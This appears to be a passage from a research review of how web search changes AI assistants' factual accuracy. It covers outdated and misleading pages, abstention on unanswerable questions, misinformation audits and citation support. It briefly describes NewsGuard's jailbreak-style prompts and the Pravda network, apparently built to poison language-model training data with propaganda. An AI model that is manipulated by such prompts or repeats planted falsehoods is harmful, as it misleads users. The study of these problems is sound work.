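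For GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, the two best models, distraction was the main cause of failure. A question about who has won the most Album of the Year awards shows how this can happen. An old page lists Tom Coyne and Serban Ghenea as tied with four wins, which was true until February 2024. A newer page names Taylor Swift, but it counts only artists. A model will answer wrongly if it just relies on the newest page or on the page that best matches the question's wording.

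To measure this, Hu and colleagues turned off search in GPT-5.4-mini, a smaller model, and gave it fixed sets of pages. With only the right pages, it answered 70.8% of the questions correctly. Adding outdated pages lowered accuracy by 6 points, and mixing in newer pages on slightly different questions brought the total drop to 15 points. When the researchers added old pages with false new dates and pages with invented facts, accuracy fell to 43.1%, and to 34.0% once they also hid the web addresses. This test is harder than an ordinary search because the researchers deliberately included misleading pages. But the drop after they hid the addresses suggests that the model relied largely on where pages came from, as many people do.

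Kale reached a different conclusion about where search goes wrong. Two annotators sorted a sample of the failed answers by cause. On the older facts, 50% to 60% of the failures started with a poor search query, and another 23% to 40% with outdated or inadequate sources. The model found the right information but reported it wrongly in only 11% to 17% of them.

The difference in questions probably explains most of the disagreement. Kale asked for single facts, and a model that has found the right page can usually copy a name from it. Many of Hu and colleagues' questions require a model to combine several conflicting pages. The studies also classify errors differently. When a search returns both an outdated page and a correct one, an annotator might attribute the error to the sources, while under Hu and colleagues' test it would count as the model's error for choosing badly. The main risk for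 a user is therefore that the assistant searches for the wrong thing when the question is simple, or combines the results badly when it is complicated.

Models can also fail because they don't read the pages they find. In *Retrieved but Not Read*, Walters, Chen and Toni (2026) studied 225 facts that had changed after the models' training ended, including footballers' clubs, company figures and drug labels. They tested GPT-5.6 Luna, the lightest of OpenAI's three GPT-5.6 models, with its own search tool. For each fact, they also gave Luna and six set-ups of openly available models the same ten saved search results and tools for opening the pages.

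Search helped every model, raising accuracy by 27 to 42 points when the question was whether a statement was accurate. On plain questions, such as which club Bernardo Silva plays for, the models with search were right 86% to 95% of the time, excluding questions they declined to answer. Luna answered only 23% of such questions correctly from memory. Gemma 4 31B gained 2 points on Hu and colleagues' questions but at least 27 when judging statements here, so the size of the gain depends heavily on what people ask.

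The models often answered from the snippets, the short extracts that a search engine shows under each result. In 54% of the cases where Luna used its own search, it opened no pages. In August 2026, Walters and colleagues asked it to check the statement that Alex Chriss is the CEO of PayPal, although Enrique Lores had taken over as CEO on 1 March. Luna ran one search, limited to PayPal's website and with Chriss's name in the query, and opened none of the 18 results. It then confirmed the statement, citing an outdated article on the company's site.

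With the saved results, answers based only on snippets were out of date 6.4% of the time, compared with 1.3% when the model opened a page and cited it. Part of that gap may come from differences between the models, because the weakest one, Qwen3-8B, also skipped the pages most often. Walters and colleagues avoided this problem in another test by pasting the relevant Wikipedia page into the prompt for each of 50 outdated sports claims. When Gemma 4 31B had to find the page itself, it accepted 14 of the claims, and it had opened no pages in any of those 14 cases. When the page was in the prompt, it accepted none. Qwen3-8B still accepted 8, down from 16.

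Some models read the right page and still give the old answer. To see how this happens, Walters and colleagues examined the internal processing of three of the open models. A language model works out its next word through a series of layers, and researchers can estimate which word is most likely at each one. The prompts stated a footballer's old club as a fact, and some also included his current Wikipedia page, which named the new one. In Qwen3-8B's failures, the new club became more likely than the old one in the upper layers, but the old club overtook it just before the model answered, so the page had affected the model but not enough to change its answer. Walters and colleagues describe this as a pattern and not a proven cause, and few users would begin by telling an assistant the wrong club. But people do put outdated beliefs into their questions, and the PayPal case shows that an assistant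 can go along with them.

### Newer models and everyday questions

When a company reports that its new search assistant makes fewer errors, the improvement may come from the search, the model or both. To remove differences in search, Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues (2025) tested 15 models with the same search tool in *The FACTS Leaderboard*. The models scored between 60.0% and 83.8%. On a separate test of what they could recall without tools, their scores varied far more, from 15.8% to 76.4%. The two tests use different questions, so the difference between a model's scores doesn't measure its gain from search.

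The scores show that knowing a lot and searching well are separate skills. Claude 4.5 Sonnet Thinking scored 29.0% from memory and 74.5% with search. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored more than twice as high from memory, at 63.2%, but only 63.9% with search. GPT-5.1 scored well below the older GPT-5 on both tests. Google made the benchmark, and its Gemini 3 Pro came first on both tests.

OpenAI's *Factuality on ChatGPT Production Traffic (Browsing Enabled)*, another chart from the GPT-5 card, uses prompts that resemble real ChatGPT conversations, most of which are unlike the questions researchers put in tests. With browsing on, 4.8% of gpt-5-thinking's answers contained at least one major factual error, compared with 22.0% of o3's. Gpt-5-thinking also made almost as many correct claims per answer as o3, 7.2 against 7.7, so it wasn't more accurate just because it said less. GPT-4o, which had done so well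 on LongFact, had an error rate close to o3's, with major errors in 20.6% of its answers.

OpenAI reported that gpt-5-thinking made far fewer errors than o3 in everyday use. Both models could browse, so the improvement came from the model or from the way it used search. The card has no figures for the same conversations with browsing off, so this result is not evidence that search itself reduces errors.

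OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (December 2025) comes closer to comparing the same model with and without search. It reports that GPT-5.2 Thinking, with browsing on, got fewer than 1% of its claims wrong in each of five areas, including law, finance and current events. Samaa TV, a Pakistani broadcaster, reported an overall hallucination rate of 10.9%, which fell to 5.8% with web access. According to the website Aigazine, 5.8% is the share of answers with at least one major error. If 10.9% measures the same thing, search nearly halved the number of answers to everyday questions that had major errors. The comparison is tentative because these are second-hand reports of OpenAI's figures, but the size of the effect is plausible.

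The same reports allow a rough comparison between adding search and moving to a newer model. Without web access, moving from GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.2 lowered the error rate from 12.7% to 10.9%, according to Samaa TV, a much smaller improvement than the one from search. With search on for both models, the move brought a larger improvement. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.2* reported 30% fewer answers with errors, and heise's *GPT-5.2* gave the rates as 8.8% for GPT-5.1 and 6.2% for GPT-5.2. In this case, adding search helped more than moving to the newer model. The opposite was true of o3, whose replacement made fewer errors on biographies without search than o3 made with it.

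Error rates are mainly worth comparing within a single card, because the same model's results can differ widely between cards. In the August 2025 chart, gpt-5-thinking got 4.5% of its claims wrong and made a major error in 4.8% of its answers. By December, Aigazine's figures for GPT-5 Thinking were 1.1% of claims and 7.3% of answers. The claim error rate had fallen to about a quarter of its earlier level while the answer error rate had risen, which suggests that OpenAI had changed the prompts or the grading.

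More recent cards report further progress, again by comparing models. In July 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) used conversations in which people had flagged a factual error. GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest of the new models, made slightly fewer errors than GPT-5.5 and was significantly less likely to repeat the flagged one. A month later, OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026) reported that an updated Sol made roughly 60% fewer factual errors than GPT-5.5 Instant, the model it was replacing in ChatGPT. Luna made over 60% fewer on difficult medical, legal and financial questions and about 30% fewer on the rest. OpenAI chose these prompts because models tend to fail on them, and warns that the rates don't reflect ordinary use. The card doesn't show how much search contributed.

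Kale, Hu and colleagues, and Walters and colleagues all tested models older than GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI described in its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026). Better models might gain less from search because they have fewer errors left to fix, and Kale's larger models did gain less than the smaller ones. On Hu and colleagues' harder questions, though, the models that gained least were small ones that couldn't make much use of what they found. Even the strongest model will need to search and open the page it finds to answer questions about events after its training ended, such as the appointment of a new PayPal CEO.

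## When search finds no reliable answer

Nearly all the questions in those tests had an answer that a good search could find. But people also ask about things that nobody knows, things that never happened, and things they describe too vaguely for anyone to look up. In these cases, an assistant should decline to answer, correct the question or ask what the person means. Search makes models somewhat worse at this, though for most models the effect is smaller than the published averages. A separate problem is that search can return false answers.

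### Questions that have no answer

In *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models*, Xie, Gopinath and colleagues at Apple and Duke University (2026) tested nine language models with and without search on 1,188 questions. Half of the questions were unanswerable. The other half were answerable questions of similar meaning and length, so that a model couldn't spot the unanswerable ones by their style. By default, the models searched a copy of Wikipedia up to ten times per question.

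| Why there is no answer | Example | Correct abstentions without search | With search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody knows yet | Who won the 2030 World Cup in football? | 65.0% | 60.4% |
| The question assumes something false | How many eggs do tigers lay? | 69.6% | 60.7% |
| The question leaves out something essential | What is the capital of Georgia? | 27.7% | 22.0% |

The main measures were answer accuracy, the share of answerable questions that a model got right, and abstention accuracy, the share of unanswerable ones on which it abstained. Besides outright refusals, abstentions included correcting a false premise, such as by pointing out that tigers don't lay eggs, and asking for clarification, such as whether the user meant the country or the American state. GPT-4o-mini graded the replies. A human agreed with 84 of a sample of 100 grades, and in most of the other cases GPT-4o-mini had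 counted a reply as an abstention and the human had not.

Xie and colleagues reported that search raised answer accuracy by 24.0% and lowered abstention accuracy by 12.8%. These are relative changes. Answer accuracy rose 13.3 percentage points, from 55.5% to 68.8%, and abstention accuracy fell 7.0 points, from 54.7% to 47.7%. However, the abstention scores listed for the nine models without search average about 54%, not 54.7%, so the fall in abstention accuracy is about 6 points.

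More than half of the fall came from one small model, Hermes3-3B, whose abstention accuracy dropped from 60.8% to 27.5%. The other eight lost about 2.5 points on average, though one of them, Kimi-K2, improved slightly. Excluding Hermes, search barely changed abstention accuracy on questions about the unknown and lowered it by about 4 points on each of the other two kinds. Even without search, the models were bad at detecting missing details, so an assistant that tells a traveller to Atlanta that the capital of Georgia is Tbilisi might well have made the same mistake without searching.

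### Why a related page passes for an answer

A search engine only ranks pages, so it nearly always returns something, even when no page contains the answer. The text is usually about the right subject, and a model that has learned to write answers from retrieved text tends to answer anyway. Xie and colleagues give the example of a request for two dragons that a cotton rat can eat. Without search, GPT-4o-mini answered that dragons are mythical. With search, it found the Australian and Chinese water dragons, which are real lizards, and listed them as animals that might eat the rat. Kimi-K2 first answered that Atlantis has no accepted location, but after one search it gave coordinates for it in Mauritania.

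The researchers picked those cases as illustrations, but they also had a model sort the retrieved documents. Only 13% to 22% of the documents retrieved for unanswerable questions contained any sign that the question was flawed or had no answer. People mostly write down what they know, so few pages state, for example, that tigers don't lay eggs. When none of the documents contained such a sign, the six models in this analysis abstained correctly only 16% to 20% of the time, compared with 89% to 99% when every document did. Some of that gap may come from the questions, because a premise that many pages have debunked is probably easier for a model to reject.

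Better search doesn't necessarily help models abstain when they should. Xie and colleagues also gave six of the models live web search. On average, these models answered slightly more questions correctly than with Wikipedia (72.3% against 71.4%) but abstained correctly less often (46.5% against 50.2%). With a messy collection of web text that left out Wikipedia, they abstained about as well as with Wikipedia. Useless results may be easier to dismiss when there are no useful ones mixed in.

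Joren, Zhang and colleagues (2024), at Google and two universities, had described much of this earlier in *Sufficient Context*. They defined sufficient documents as those with enough information to support a plausible, definite answer. For example, a document saying that Ali lives in Paris isn't sufficient on its own to answer which country Ali lives in, because there is also a Paris in Texas. If the document also says that Ali took a weekend train to Marseille, it is sufficient.

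In one study, models abstained less when they were given documents. Gemini 1.5 Pro's abstention rate fell from 100% to 18.6%, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's from 84.1% to 52%, and GPT-4o's only from 34.4% to 31.2%. Much of this drop is desirable, because a model should answer when its documents contain the answer. But the models also answered when the documents were insufficient, and those answers were often wrong. They still got 35% to 62% of such questions right, through knowledge from training, a lucky guess or a sensible inference. Making a model abstain whenever its documents are insufficient would lose those correct answers.

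So an assistant can get more questions right and more questions wrong at the same time, if both gains come out of its abstentions. Here is an invented example with 100 questions, of which 80 have an answer and 20 don't:

| | Without search | With search |
|---|---|---|
| Answerable: right | 50 | 68 |
| Answerable: wrong | 5 | 6 |
| Answerable: abstained | 25 | 6 |
| Unanswerable: abstained | 15 | 6 |
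| Unanswerable: answered anyway | 5 | 14 |
| **All wrong answers** | **10** | **20** |

If a correct abstention counts as a success, the score rises from 65 to 74 with search, and a company could fairly report that search had made its assistant more accurate. But the number of confident wrong answers doubles, and an answer is slightly less likely to be right (77% with search, compared with 83% without it).

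### More searching and more reasoning

Allowing more searches didn't fix the problem. Xie and colleagues raised o4-mini's search limit per question from 0 to 19. Its overall accuracy, averaged over the two kinds of question, rose from 57.4% to 60.9% by the third search and then drifted down to 60.1%. Abstention accuracy fell from 52.3% to 46.3% over the whole range.

They also measured "tokens per correctness", the total number of tokens (words and pieces of words) divided by the number of right answers and right abstentions. Tokens the model writes count in full, tokens it reads count for a quarter, and each search adds 500. For o4-mini, the figure was about 700 with no searches, 4,700 with up to three and 9,100 with up to 19, so raising the limit from three to 19 nearly doubled it with no benefit.

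More reasoning had a similar but much weaker effect. When o4-mini went from low to high reasoning effort, its answer accuracy rose by half a point, to 74.6%, and its abstention accuracy fell by 1.2 points, to 45.4%. That fall is about seven replies out of 594 unanswerable questions, too few to support a firm conclusion. The cost nearly tripled. A "deep research" version of o4-mini, built to search at length and write a report, answered the most questions correctly and abstained least. It used 38,900 tokens per success.

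A long conversation can also make a model less likely to abstain when a question has no answer. Xie and colleagues tested GPT-4o-mini by placing up to eight other questions before an unanswerable one. The model became less likely to abstain on the last question if the earlier ones had answers, but stayed about as likely to abstain, or became slightly more likely, if they didn't.

Changing the prompt improved abstention more than adding documents did. Xie and colleagues told six of the models that a question might be unanswerable and that "I don't know" was an acceptable reply, which raised abstention accuracy from 50.2% to 60.2%. Adding a few worked examples raised it to 63.4%, and asking the model to judge first whether the question could be answered raised it to 61.5%. Each method lowered answer accuracy by 1.5 to 1.8 points. They also tried adding ten invented articles per question that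 explained why the information was unavailable. This gained only 3.6 points, perhaps because the articles ranked too low to reach the models.

The worked examples gained 13.2 points on unanswerable questions and lost 1.8 on answerable ones, so they raise the overall score if more than about one question in eight is unanswerable. Half the questions in this test were unanswerable, but nobody has published the share for a real assistant. Wrong answers usually do more harm than abstentions, which would favour using the examples even when the share is lower.

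Joren and colleagues tried a more selective method. They scored each answer by combining the model's confidence in it with a verdict on whether the documents were sufficient, and withheld answers with low scores. The share of correct answers among those that remained rose by 2% to 10%. The second signal may be useful because, as Kale found, stated confidence is less reliable with search. Training models on examples with "I don't know" as the answer worked less well, and the retrained models still gave wrong answers more often than they abstained.

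### Abstaining when a search would have helped

An assistant can also give up too easily. Pathirage and Srijomkwan (2026), in *Confident Fools or Careful Searchers?*, wrote 400 multiple-choice questions, each with "not enough information" as an extra option. Half were general knowledge questions, such as which agreement regulates the trade in conventional arms. The other half came from news stories of 17 and 18 November 2025, after the models' training had ended, such as which precious metal had fallen by 3,900 rupees per 10 grams in New Delhi.

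GPT-5 mini and Grok 4 Fast searched on at least 90% of the news questions but only 1% of the general ones. Mistral Small also had a search tool but used it on only 39 of 191 news questions, and it got 38 of those right. On the other 152, it abstained 90 times and answered correctly 42 times and wrongly 20 times. It seems to have often detected that it lacked the information but still didn't search, although it may simply abstain a lot.

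The wording of a question strongly affected whether the assistant searched the web. GPT-5 mini searched for 98% of news questions that contained a year or a word such as "recent", and 82% of those that didn't. Mistral Small searched for 34% and 2%, respectively. Someone who asks who runs a company, without adding "now", may therefore get an answer from the model's training data instead of a search.

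The comparison between products is unreliable because Mistral Small was told to search only for current information or obscure facts, while a programming mistake kept those instructions from GPT-5 mini. Two other models' search behaviour was also impossible to interpret. But GPT-5 mini's results help to balance Xie and colleagues' findings. With search, its abstentions on news questions fell from 50% to 14% and its wrong answers from about 14% to under 4%. Search can reduce both when the web has a reliable answer, so the invented example above applies only to questions without one.

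### When the web supplies a false answer

Documents can be sufficient, in Joren and colleagues' sense, and still be false. For example, a page containing an invented quotation supports a definite answer to the question of what a politician said. In each edition of its audit, NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites and tracks false claims, tests chatbots on ten false claims then circulating online. One claim in August 2025, from a Russian influence operation, was that the speaker of Moldova's parliament, Igor Grosu, had compared Moldovans to a "flock of sheep".

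According to NewsGuard's *AI False Information Rate Nearly Doubles in One Year* (2025), ten leading chatbots repeated false claims in 35% of their replies in August 2025, up from 18% a year earlier. Over the same period, the share of prompts they declined to answer fell from 31% to zero. NewsGuard blamed web search, which let the chatbots answer questions about current events but exposed them to unreliable sites.

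The chatbots also corrected more false claims than before. NewsGuard (2025) acknowledged in its press release that a broader failure rate, which counts refusals as well as repeated falsehoods, had dropped from 49% to 35%. Correct replies therefore rose from 51% to 65%, while false ones nearly doubled, much as in the invented example. False replies increased partly because the chatbots answered more often, but their share of answered prompts also rose, from 26% to 35%.

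Two other NewsGuard editions from that summer, the June 2025 report and *July 2025 — AI False Claim Monitor* (2025), make the yearly comparison look less reliable.

| Edition | Repeated the false claim | Gave no answer | Corrected the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2024 | 18% | 31% | 51% |
| June 2025 | 28% | 12% | 60% |
| July 2025 | 20% | 5% | 75% |
| August 2025 | 35% | 0% | 65% |

If NewsGuard had published its anniversary report a month earlier, it would have found that refusals had almost vanished while false replies had risen by only 2 points. Chatbots don't change enough between July and August to explain the difference, but the ten claims tested also change, and some are much harder to check than others. In NewsGuard's *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor — January 2026* (2026), the rate of false replies for 11 chatbots was just over 28%. The fall in refusals is clear, but the rise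 in false replies could be small or large.

The audits can't isolate the effect of search either. Axios' *Popular chatbots amplify misinformation* (2025) noted that during the year companies had both given chatbots web access and made them decline fewer prompts. Perplexity also doesn't fit NewsGuard's explanation well, because it was built around web search from the start. The Decoder reported that Perplexity corrected every false claim in August 2024 but repeated 46.67% of them a year later, which is 14 of 30 replies.

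The choice of prompts also raises the failure rate. According to Euronews (2025), NewsGuard tests each claim with a neutral question, a leading question that assumes the claim is true, and a malicious request meant to get around the chatbot's safeguards. NewsGuard's *Frequently Asked Questions About Our Methodology* defends this as testing models where the stakes are highest. That is reasonable for a stress test, but the 35% isn't the chance that an ordinary news question gets a false answer. Audits by broadcasters come closer to measuring that. NewsGuard also has a commercial interest in the problem, because it supplies data that AI companies use to train their models and build safeguards.

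NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026), a later test, left out the malicious prompts and compared chatbots with ordinary search results. Reporters worked with NewsGuard on 15 false narratives spread by Russia, China and Iran, and asked six chatbots a neutral and a leading question about each. The chatbots debunked the narrative about three-quarters of the time. They failed to challenge it less often than the first page of search results did, even though NPR counted a results page as failing only if every relevant link repeated the falsehood. On average, the AI summaries above search results did worse than the links. Google's summaries debunked most of the narratives, while Bing's failed to debunk most of those for which they appeared.

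Some failed replies included a warning, but placed it where few readers would see it. When the testers asked about a claim that Ukrainian soldiers were staying in France illegally after medical treatment, Meta AI attributed it to the magazine Le Point, which had never reported it. The chatbot mentioned only in the sixth paragraph that it couldn't find official confirmation. Google objected that many of the failed replies gave useful context and links, and that such queries are rare. Google is probably right that they are rare, and this objection applies to every result in this part of the research.

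### Planted pages or empty topics

Researchers disagree about why chatbots pick up pro-Russian claims. One side thinks someone is planting them. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026), a paper on a European language model, summarises the evidence and explains why the developers removed such material from their training data. In February 2024 VIGINUM, a French government agency, exposed a network of more than 190 websites that spread pro-Russian propaganda in many languages. Later investigators, who call it the Pravda network, counted over 3.6 million articles in 2024. Because the sites seemed to make little effort to reach human readers, the investigators concluded that they existed mainly to flood the training data of language models, a tactic known as LLM grooming. In March 2025 NewsGuard found that ten chatbots repeated the network's claims in about a third of their replies. In NewsGuard's *May 2025 —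 AI Misinformation Monitor of Leading AI Chatbots* (2025), they either repeated such claims or failed to respond 24% of the time.

The other side blames data voids, topics on which reliable sources have published little or nothing. In *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025) criticised NewsGuard for not publishing all its prompts, for choosing obscure ones, and for counting replies that mentioned a claim only to flag it as disinformation. They ran 13 prompts on ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Grok, four times in Manchester and four times in Bern. Of the 416 replies, 21 (5%) supported the false claim and 34 (8%) cited a Pravda site, but only four used a Pravda link to support a false claim.

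All 34 citations came in reply to narrow prompts. These were either NewsGuard's own or based on details found only in Pravda stories, such as claims about biological laboratories in Armenia. The three prompts about widely debunked claims produced no citations. Alyukov and colleagues argued that successful grooming would have shown up in replies to all kinds of prompts, and concluded that the chatbots cited Pravda because they could find nothing better.

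That is good evidence that the network has little influence on well-covered subjects, though it rests on only three prompts. It is weaker evidence against planting. The argument fits a propagandist who wants to change what models learn in training. But all four chatbots could also search the web when answering, though they did not have to, according to the study's appendix, *Additional methodological details* (2025). A propagandist who wants to reach a search tool should write about topics that nobody else covers, so that the planted page fills a data void. In *Talking points*, Maristany de las Casas (2025) says hostile states may be targeting data voids in this way, and Lawfare also says disinformation exploits them. Alyukov and colleagues acknowledge that someone can create a void on purpose.

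The two sides are therefore partly answering different questions. The network's size and apparent purpose suggest that somebody is trying to influence chatbots, but the 5% figure is a reason to doubt that they often succeed, at least with people who don't ask about obscure stories in the propagandists' own terms.

If chatbots make errors because reliable coverage is missing, publishing corrections should help. Morgan Wack, who studies digital persuasion at the University of Zurich, told NPR that chatbots are more often inaccurate where questionable sources are common and reliable ones are scarce, and that fact checks may greatly improve a model's answers once they enter its training data. That can take months, while search should in principle make a correction available the same day. But when Full Fact (2026), a British fact-checking charity, asked several models about fake images and false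 claims, some repeated the falsehoods even after it had published its corrections.

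## Whether the cited pages support the answer

Search assistants cite sources so that readers can check their answers, but the cited pages often don't contain the information. Between 2023 and 2026, auditors estimated that between about a tenth and about half of statements lacked support. Much of that variation comes from differences in the questions and in what the auditors accepted as support. Answers can also become more accurate while their citations get worse, as happened with factual questions in Google's AI Overviews.

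### Four search assistants in 2023

*Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines* (Liu, Zhang and Liang, 2023) tested four search assistants on 1,450 queries each: Bing Chat, NeevaAI, Perplexity and YouChat. The queries included old Google searches, newly posted Reddit questions, and essay questions from the entrance exam of All Souls College, Oxford. The Stanford researchers began the audit within weeks of Bing Chat's launch and paid 34 people to read the answers and the cited pages. They scored citation recall, here the share of factual sentences that their citations fully support, and citation precision, the share of citations that support their sentence.

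Under this definition, every factual sentence needs a source, even "The Pope is Catholic", because some readers may not know what others find obvious. A citation that supports only part of a sentence still counts towards precision if the sentence's citations together support all of it and no single citation does.

Here is an invented answer to the earlier question about a 24-hour advice nurse:

| Sentence in the answer | Cited pages | Full support? | Citations that count |
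|---|---|---|---|
| The hospital's advice line is 555-0100. | A gives the number; B is about parking | Yes | 1 of 2 |
| Nurses answer day and night, in English and Spanish. | C gives the hours; D lists the languages | Yes | 2 of 2 |
| Members of any medical plan can call. | E limits the service to one plan | No | 0 of 1 |
| Most callers wait less than five minutes. | None | No | None given |

Two of the four sentences have full support, so citation recall is 50%. Three of the five citations count, so citation precision is 60%. The scores would be the same even if the last sentence were true or the phone number were out of date. An assistant could raise its recall by attaching dozens of pages to every sentence, but this would sharply lower its precision. It could reach 100% precision by giving only one good citation, but its recall for this four-sentence answer would be at most 25%.

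| Assistant | Citation recall | Citation precision | Fluency (out of 5) | Usefulness (out of 5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bing Chat | 58.7% | 89.5% | 4.40 | 4.34 |
| NeevaAI | 67.6% | 72.0% | 4.43 | 4.48 |
| Perplexity | 68.7% | 72.7% | 4.51 | 4.56 |
| YouChat | 11.1% | 63.6% | 4.59 | 4.62 |
| Average | 51.5% | 74.5% | 4.48 | 4.50 |

On average, barely half of the sentences were fully supported by their citations, and about a quarter of the citations didn't support the sentence they accompanied. YouChat greatly lowered the average for fully supported sentences, which was 65% across the other three assistants. NeevaAI declined to answer 23% of the queries, while the others answered almost all of them, so its results aren't fully comparable with theirs.

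Recall also depended on the question, averaging 63% on old Google searches that had a short answer and 44% on the All Souls essay questions, which no single web page is likely to answer.

One answer in the audit nearly repeated the mistake Google's Bard made at its launch. It cited NASA for the claim that the James Webb Space Telescope took the first direct image of a planet outside the solar system. The NASA page reported only that researchers had used Webb to confirm such a planet for the first time. A reader who opened the link could easily have missed the difference, because the page was about the same telescope and a planet outside the solar system.

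### Why the better-looking answers had worse citations

The annotators rated each answer's fluency and usefulness before they judged its citations. Assistants with higher usefulness ratings tended to have lower citation precision (correlation −0.96). Bing Chat had the most reliable citations and the lowest ratings, and YouChat had the reverse.

Liu and colleagues thought that copying explained this. If an assistant copies a sentence from a page and cites that page, the citation will almost certainly support the sentence, but the page may not answer the question. When the researchers asked whether cooperation or competition drives the evolution of society, Bing Chat copied statements about biological evolution, so its citations were accurate but its answer wasn't very useful. An assistant that writes more freely can address the question directly, but it is also more likely to add something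 that the page doesn't contain. On a 0-to-100 measure of how much wording the answers shared with their sources, Bing Chat scored 44 and the others scored between 22 and 30.

The explanation is plausible for Bing Chat but weaker for the rest. Perplexity copied least of the four, yet its precision was slightly higher than NeevaAI's and well above YouChat's. The correlation of −0.96 is also based on four data points, one average per assistant, and the usefulness ratings differ by less than a third of a point. In Stanford HAI's *Generative Search Engines* (2023), Nelson Liu said that people should be most suspicious of the statements that look most convincing. That goes beyond the data, because an assistant's averages can't show whether its more convincing answers had worse citations. The pattern also partly reverses for recall, since usefulness rose with recall among Bing Chat, NeevaAI and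 Perplexity. The safer conclusion is that people can't judge citations by how good the answer looks.

Liu and colleagues didn't test whether the answers in their audit were true, because they considered this too hard to judge for all but the simplest claims. They left readers to draw their own conclusions from the sources.

### Oumi's audit of AI Overviews

An audit that measured both correctness and support appeared in April 2026. At the request of The New York Times, the AI startup Oumi tested Google's AI Overviews in October 2025, when the model Gemini 2 answered the most complex questions, and again in February 2026, after Google had moved to Gemini 3. The Times article also ran elsewhere, including as Miami Herald's *How accurate are Google's AI overviews?*

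The audit used 4,326 questions from SimpleQA, OpenAI's test of short factual questions. A program typed each question into Google, expanded the overview, took a screenshot and converted the image to text. It then downloaded the cited pages and extracted the particular passages that Google's citations usually link to. Oumi analysed only the overviews in which every citation linked to a passage it could find, and did not state how many of the 4,326 searches that left.

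OpenAI's GPT-5 compared each overview with the reference answer, and HallOumi++, a language model the startup built itself, checked every sentence against the cited passages.

| | October 2025 (Gemini 2) | February 2026 (Gemini 3) |
|---|---|---|
| Overviews with the correct answer | 85% | 91% |
| Correct answers without full support | 37% | 56% |
| Overviews both correct and fully supported | About 54% (calculated) | 39% |

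In October, 85% of the overviews were correct, and the cited passages fully supported 63% of those, or about 54% of all overviews. By February, the share of correct answers had risen by 6 points, but the share that a reader could fully confirm from the cited passages had fallen by about 15 points. Correct answers without full support rose from less than a third of all overviews to just over half.

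### How accuracy can rise while support falls

To count as correct in this audit, an overview only has to get right the fact the question asks for. To count as fully supported, the cited pages must support every sentence in it. Search Engine Land's *Google AI Overviews* reports that, for a question about the former baseball pitcher Dick Drago, Google gave the correct age at death but the wrong date. GPT-5 had to check only the age.

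An overview is fully supported only if every sentence in it is, so longer overviews have more chances to fail. If each sentence independently has a 90% chance of being supported, a five-sentence overview is fully supported 59% of the time and a ten-sentence one only 35%. Gemini 3 could therefore have lowered the rate of full support just by writing longer overviews. Oumi didn't report their lengths, so we can't tell how much of the fall this explains.

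A model may also have learned the answer in training. According to the Miami Herald article, Gemini 3 gave incorrect information 28% of the time when working alone in Google's own tests, so it presumably got many of the other facts right from its training. A newer model that has learned more facts will answer more questions correctly, even if the pages it cites don't contain the answers.

When a citation doesn't support a claim, the model may have used another page without citing it, leaving the reader to find the source. In donated chats and tests with four companies' assistants, Amani and colleagues found that the citation directly after a claim supported it only 30% to 46% of the time. For ChatGPT, Claude and Grok, another 14% to 53% of claims were supported only by search results that the reply didn't cite. Assistants also often answer from search snippets without opening the page. Oumi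 acknowledged that outsiders can't see what Google gives Gemini, and that the model may draw on parts of a page outside the cited passage.

Good sources don't guarantee a correct answer either. The Decoder's *Google's AI Overviews are correct nine out of ten times, study finds* describes two examples. When asked what year Yo-Yo Ma joined the Classical Music Hall of Fame, Google linked to the organisation's website, which lists him among 165 inductees, but answered that there was no record of his induction. When asked which river lies west of Goldsboro, North Carolina, it found the right tourism website but named the Neuse River instead of the Little River.

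Sometimes even a careful reader couldn't tell from the cited pages whether an answer is correct. Google gave 1987 as the year Bob Marley's home became a museum, but the museum opened in May 1986. Google cited a Facebook post that didn't give the opening date, a travel blog with vague information, and a Wikipedia page that gave both years.

### Google's objections and Oumi's interests

Google spokesperson Ned Adriance told the Times that the study had "serious holes". He said SimpleQA contains wrong answers and doesn't reflect what people search for.

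SimpleQA's questions are unusual. OpenAI picked ones that at least one model had failed, and designed the test for models without internet access, as The Decoder pointed out. Google's accuracy on everyday factual questions is probably above 91%, but those questions don't necessarily get better citations. In the 2023 audit, citations were weakest on open-ended questions, which SimpleQA leaves out.

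Errors in SimpleQA's answer key could have made some correct overviews look wrong. Google prefers its own version, which uses about a quarter of the questions and has checked answers. Oumi replied that Gemini models' scores on the two versions are within about 3% of each other, and questioned whether it should have to test Google's product on Google's data. Its concern about independence is reasonable, but 3 percentage points would be a third of the 9% error rate it reported. Errors in the answer key matter much less for the findings on support, because checking a sentence against a passage doesn't require an answer key.

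Many news outlets repeated another estimate from the Times article, that Google gives tens of millions of wrong answers an hour. This estimate applies the 9% error rate to 5 trillion searches a year, which assumes that every search produces an overview and is as hard as a SimpleQA question. In *How Generative AI Disrupts Search*, Grossman, Liu and colleagues (2026) found overviews on 51.5% of a representative set of real queries, many of which didn't ask for a fact.

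Oumi also sells a platform that lets customers build checking models of this kind, and its post about the audit advertises free credits. It had released an earlier version, HallOumi, but not HallOumi++, so outsiders couldn't test the model behind the headline figures. The company checked some verdicts by hand and reported few errors, but the sample for HallOumi++ was only 25 overviews. The post is inconsistent about which model judged correctness, giving GPT-5 in one place and GPT-4 in another. It also doesn't explain which of HallOumi++'s finer labels, such as "inferred" and "common knowledge", counted as unsupported, so an overview may have been marked as less than fully supported just for adding that Kingston is in Jamaica.

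Perhaps the audit's biggest gap is that it didn't compare the overviews with ordinary search, so, as The Decoder noted, it can't show whether people would have found better answers in the list of links. Someone looking up Bob Marley's museum on Wikipedia would have found the same two dates. Repeating a search can also change the overview's answer from right to wrong within seconds.

### Why another audit found only one claim in nine unsupported

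A larger audit produced a much lower figure. Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026), in *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, sent Google 55,393 queries from its lists of trending searches between 13 March and 21 April 2026 and received an AI overview for 7,583 of them. They used a language model, Grok 4.1 Fast Reasoning, to split each overview into single claims, about 13 on average, and compare every claim with the text of the cited pages.

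| Verdict | Share of 98,020 claims |
|---|---|
| A cited page states the claim directly | 84.6% |
| The pages support it only in broader terms | 4.4% |
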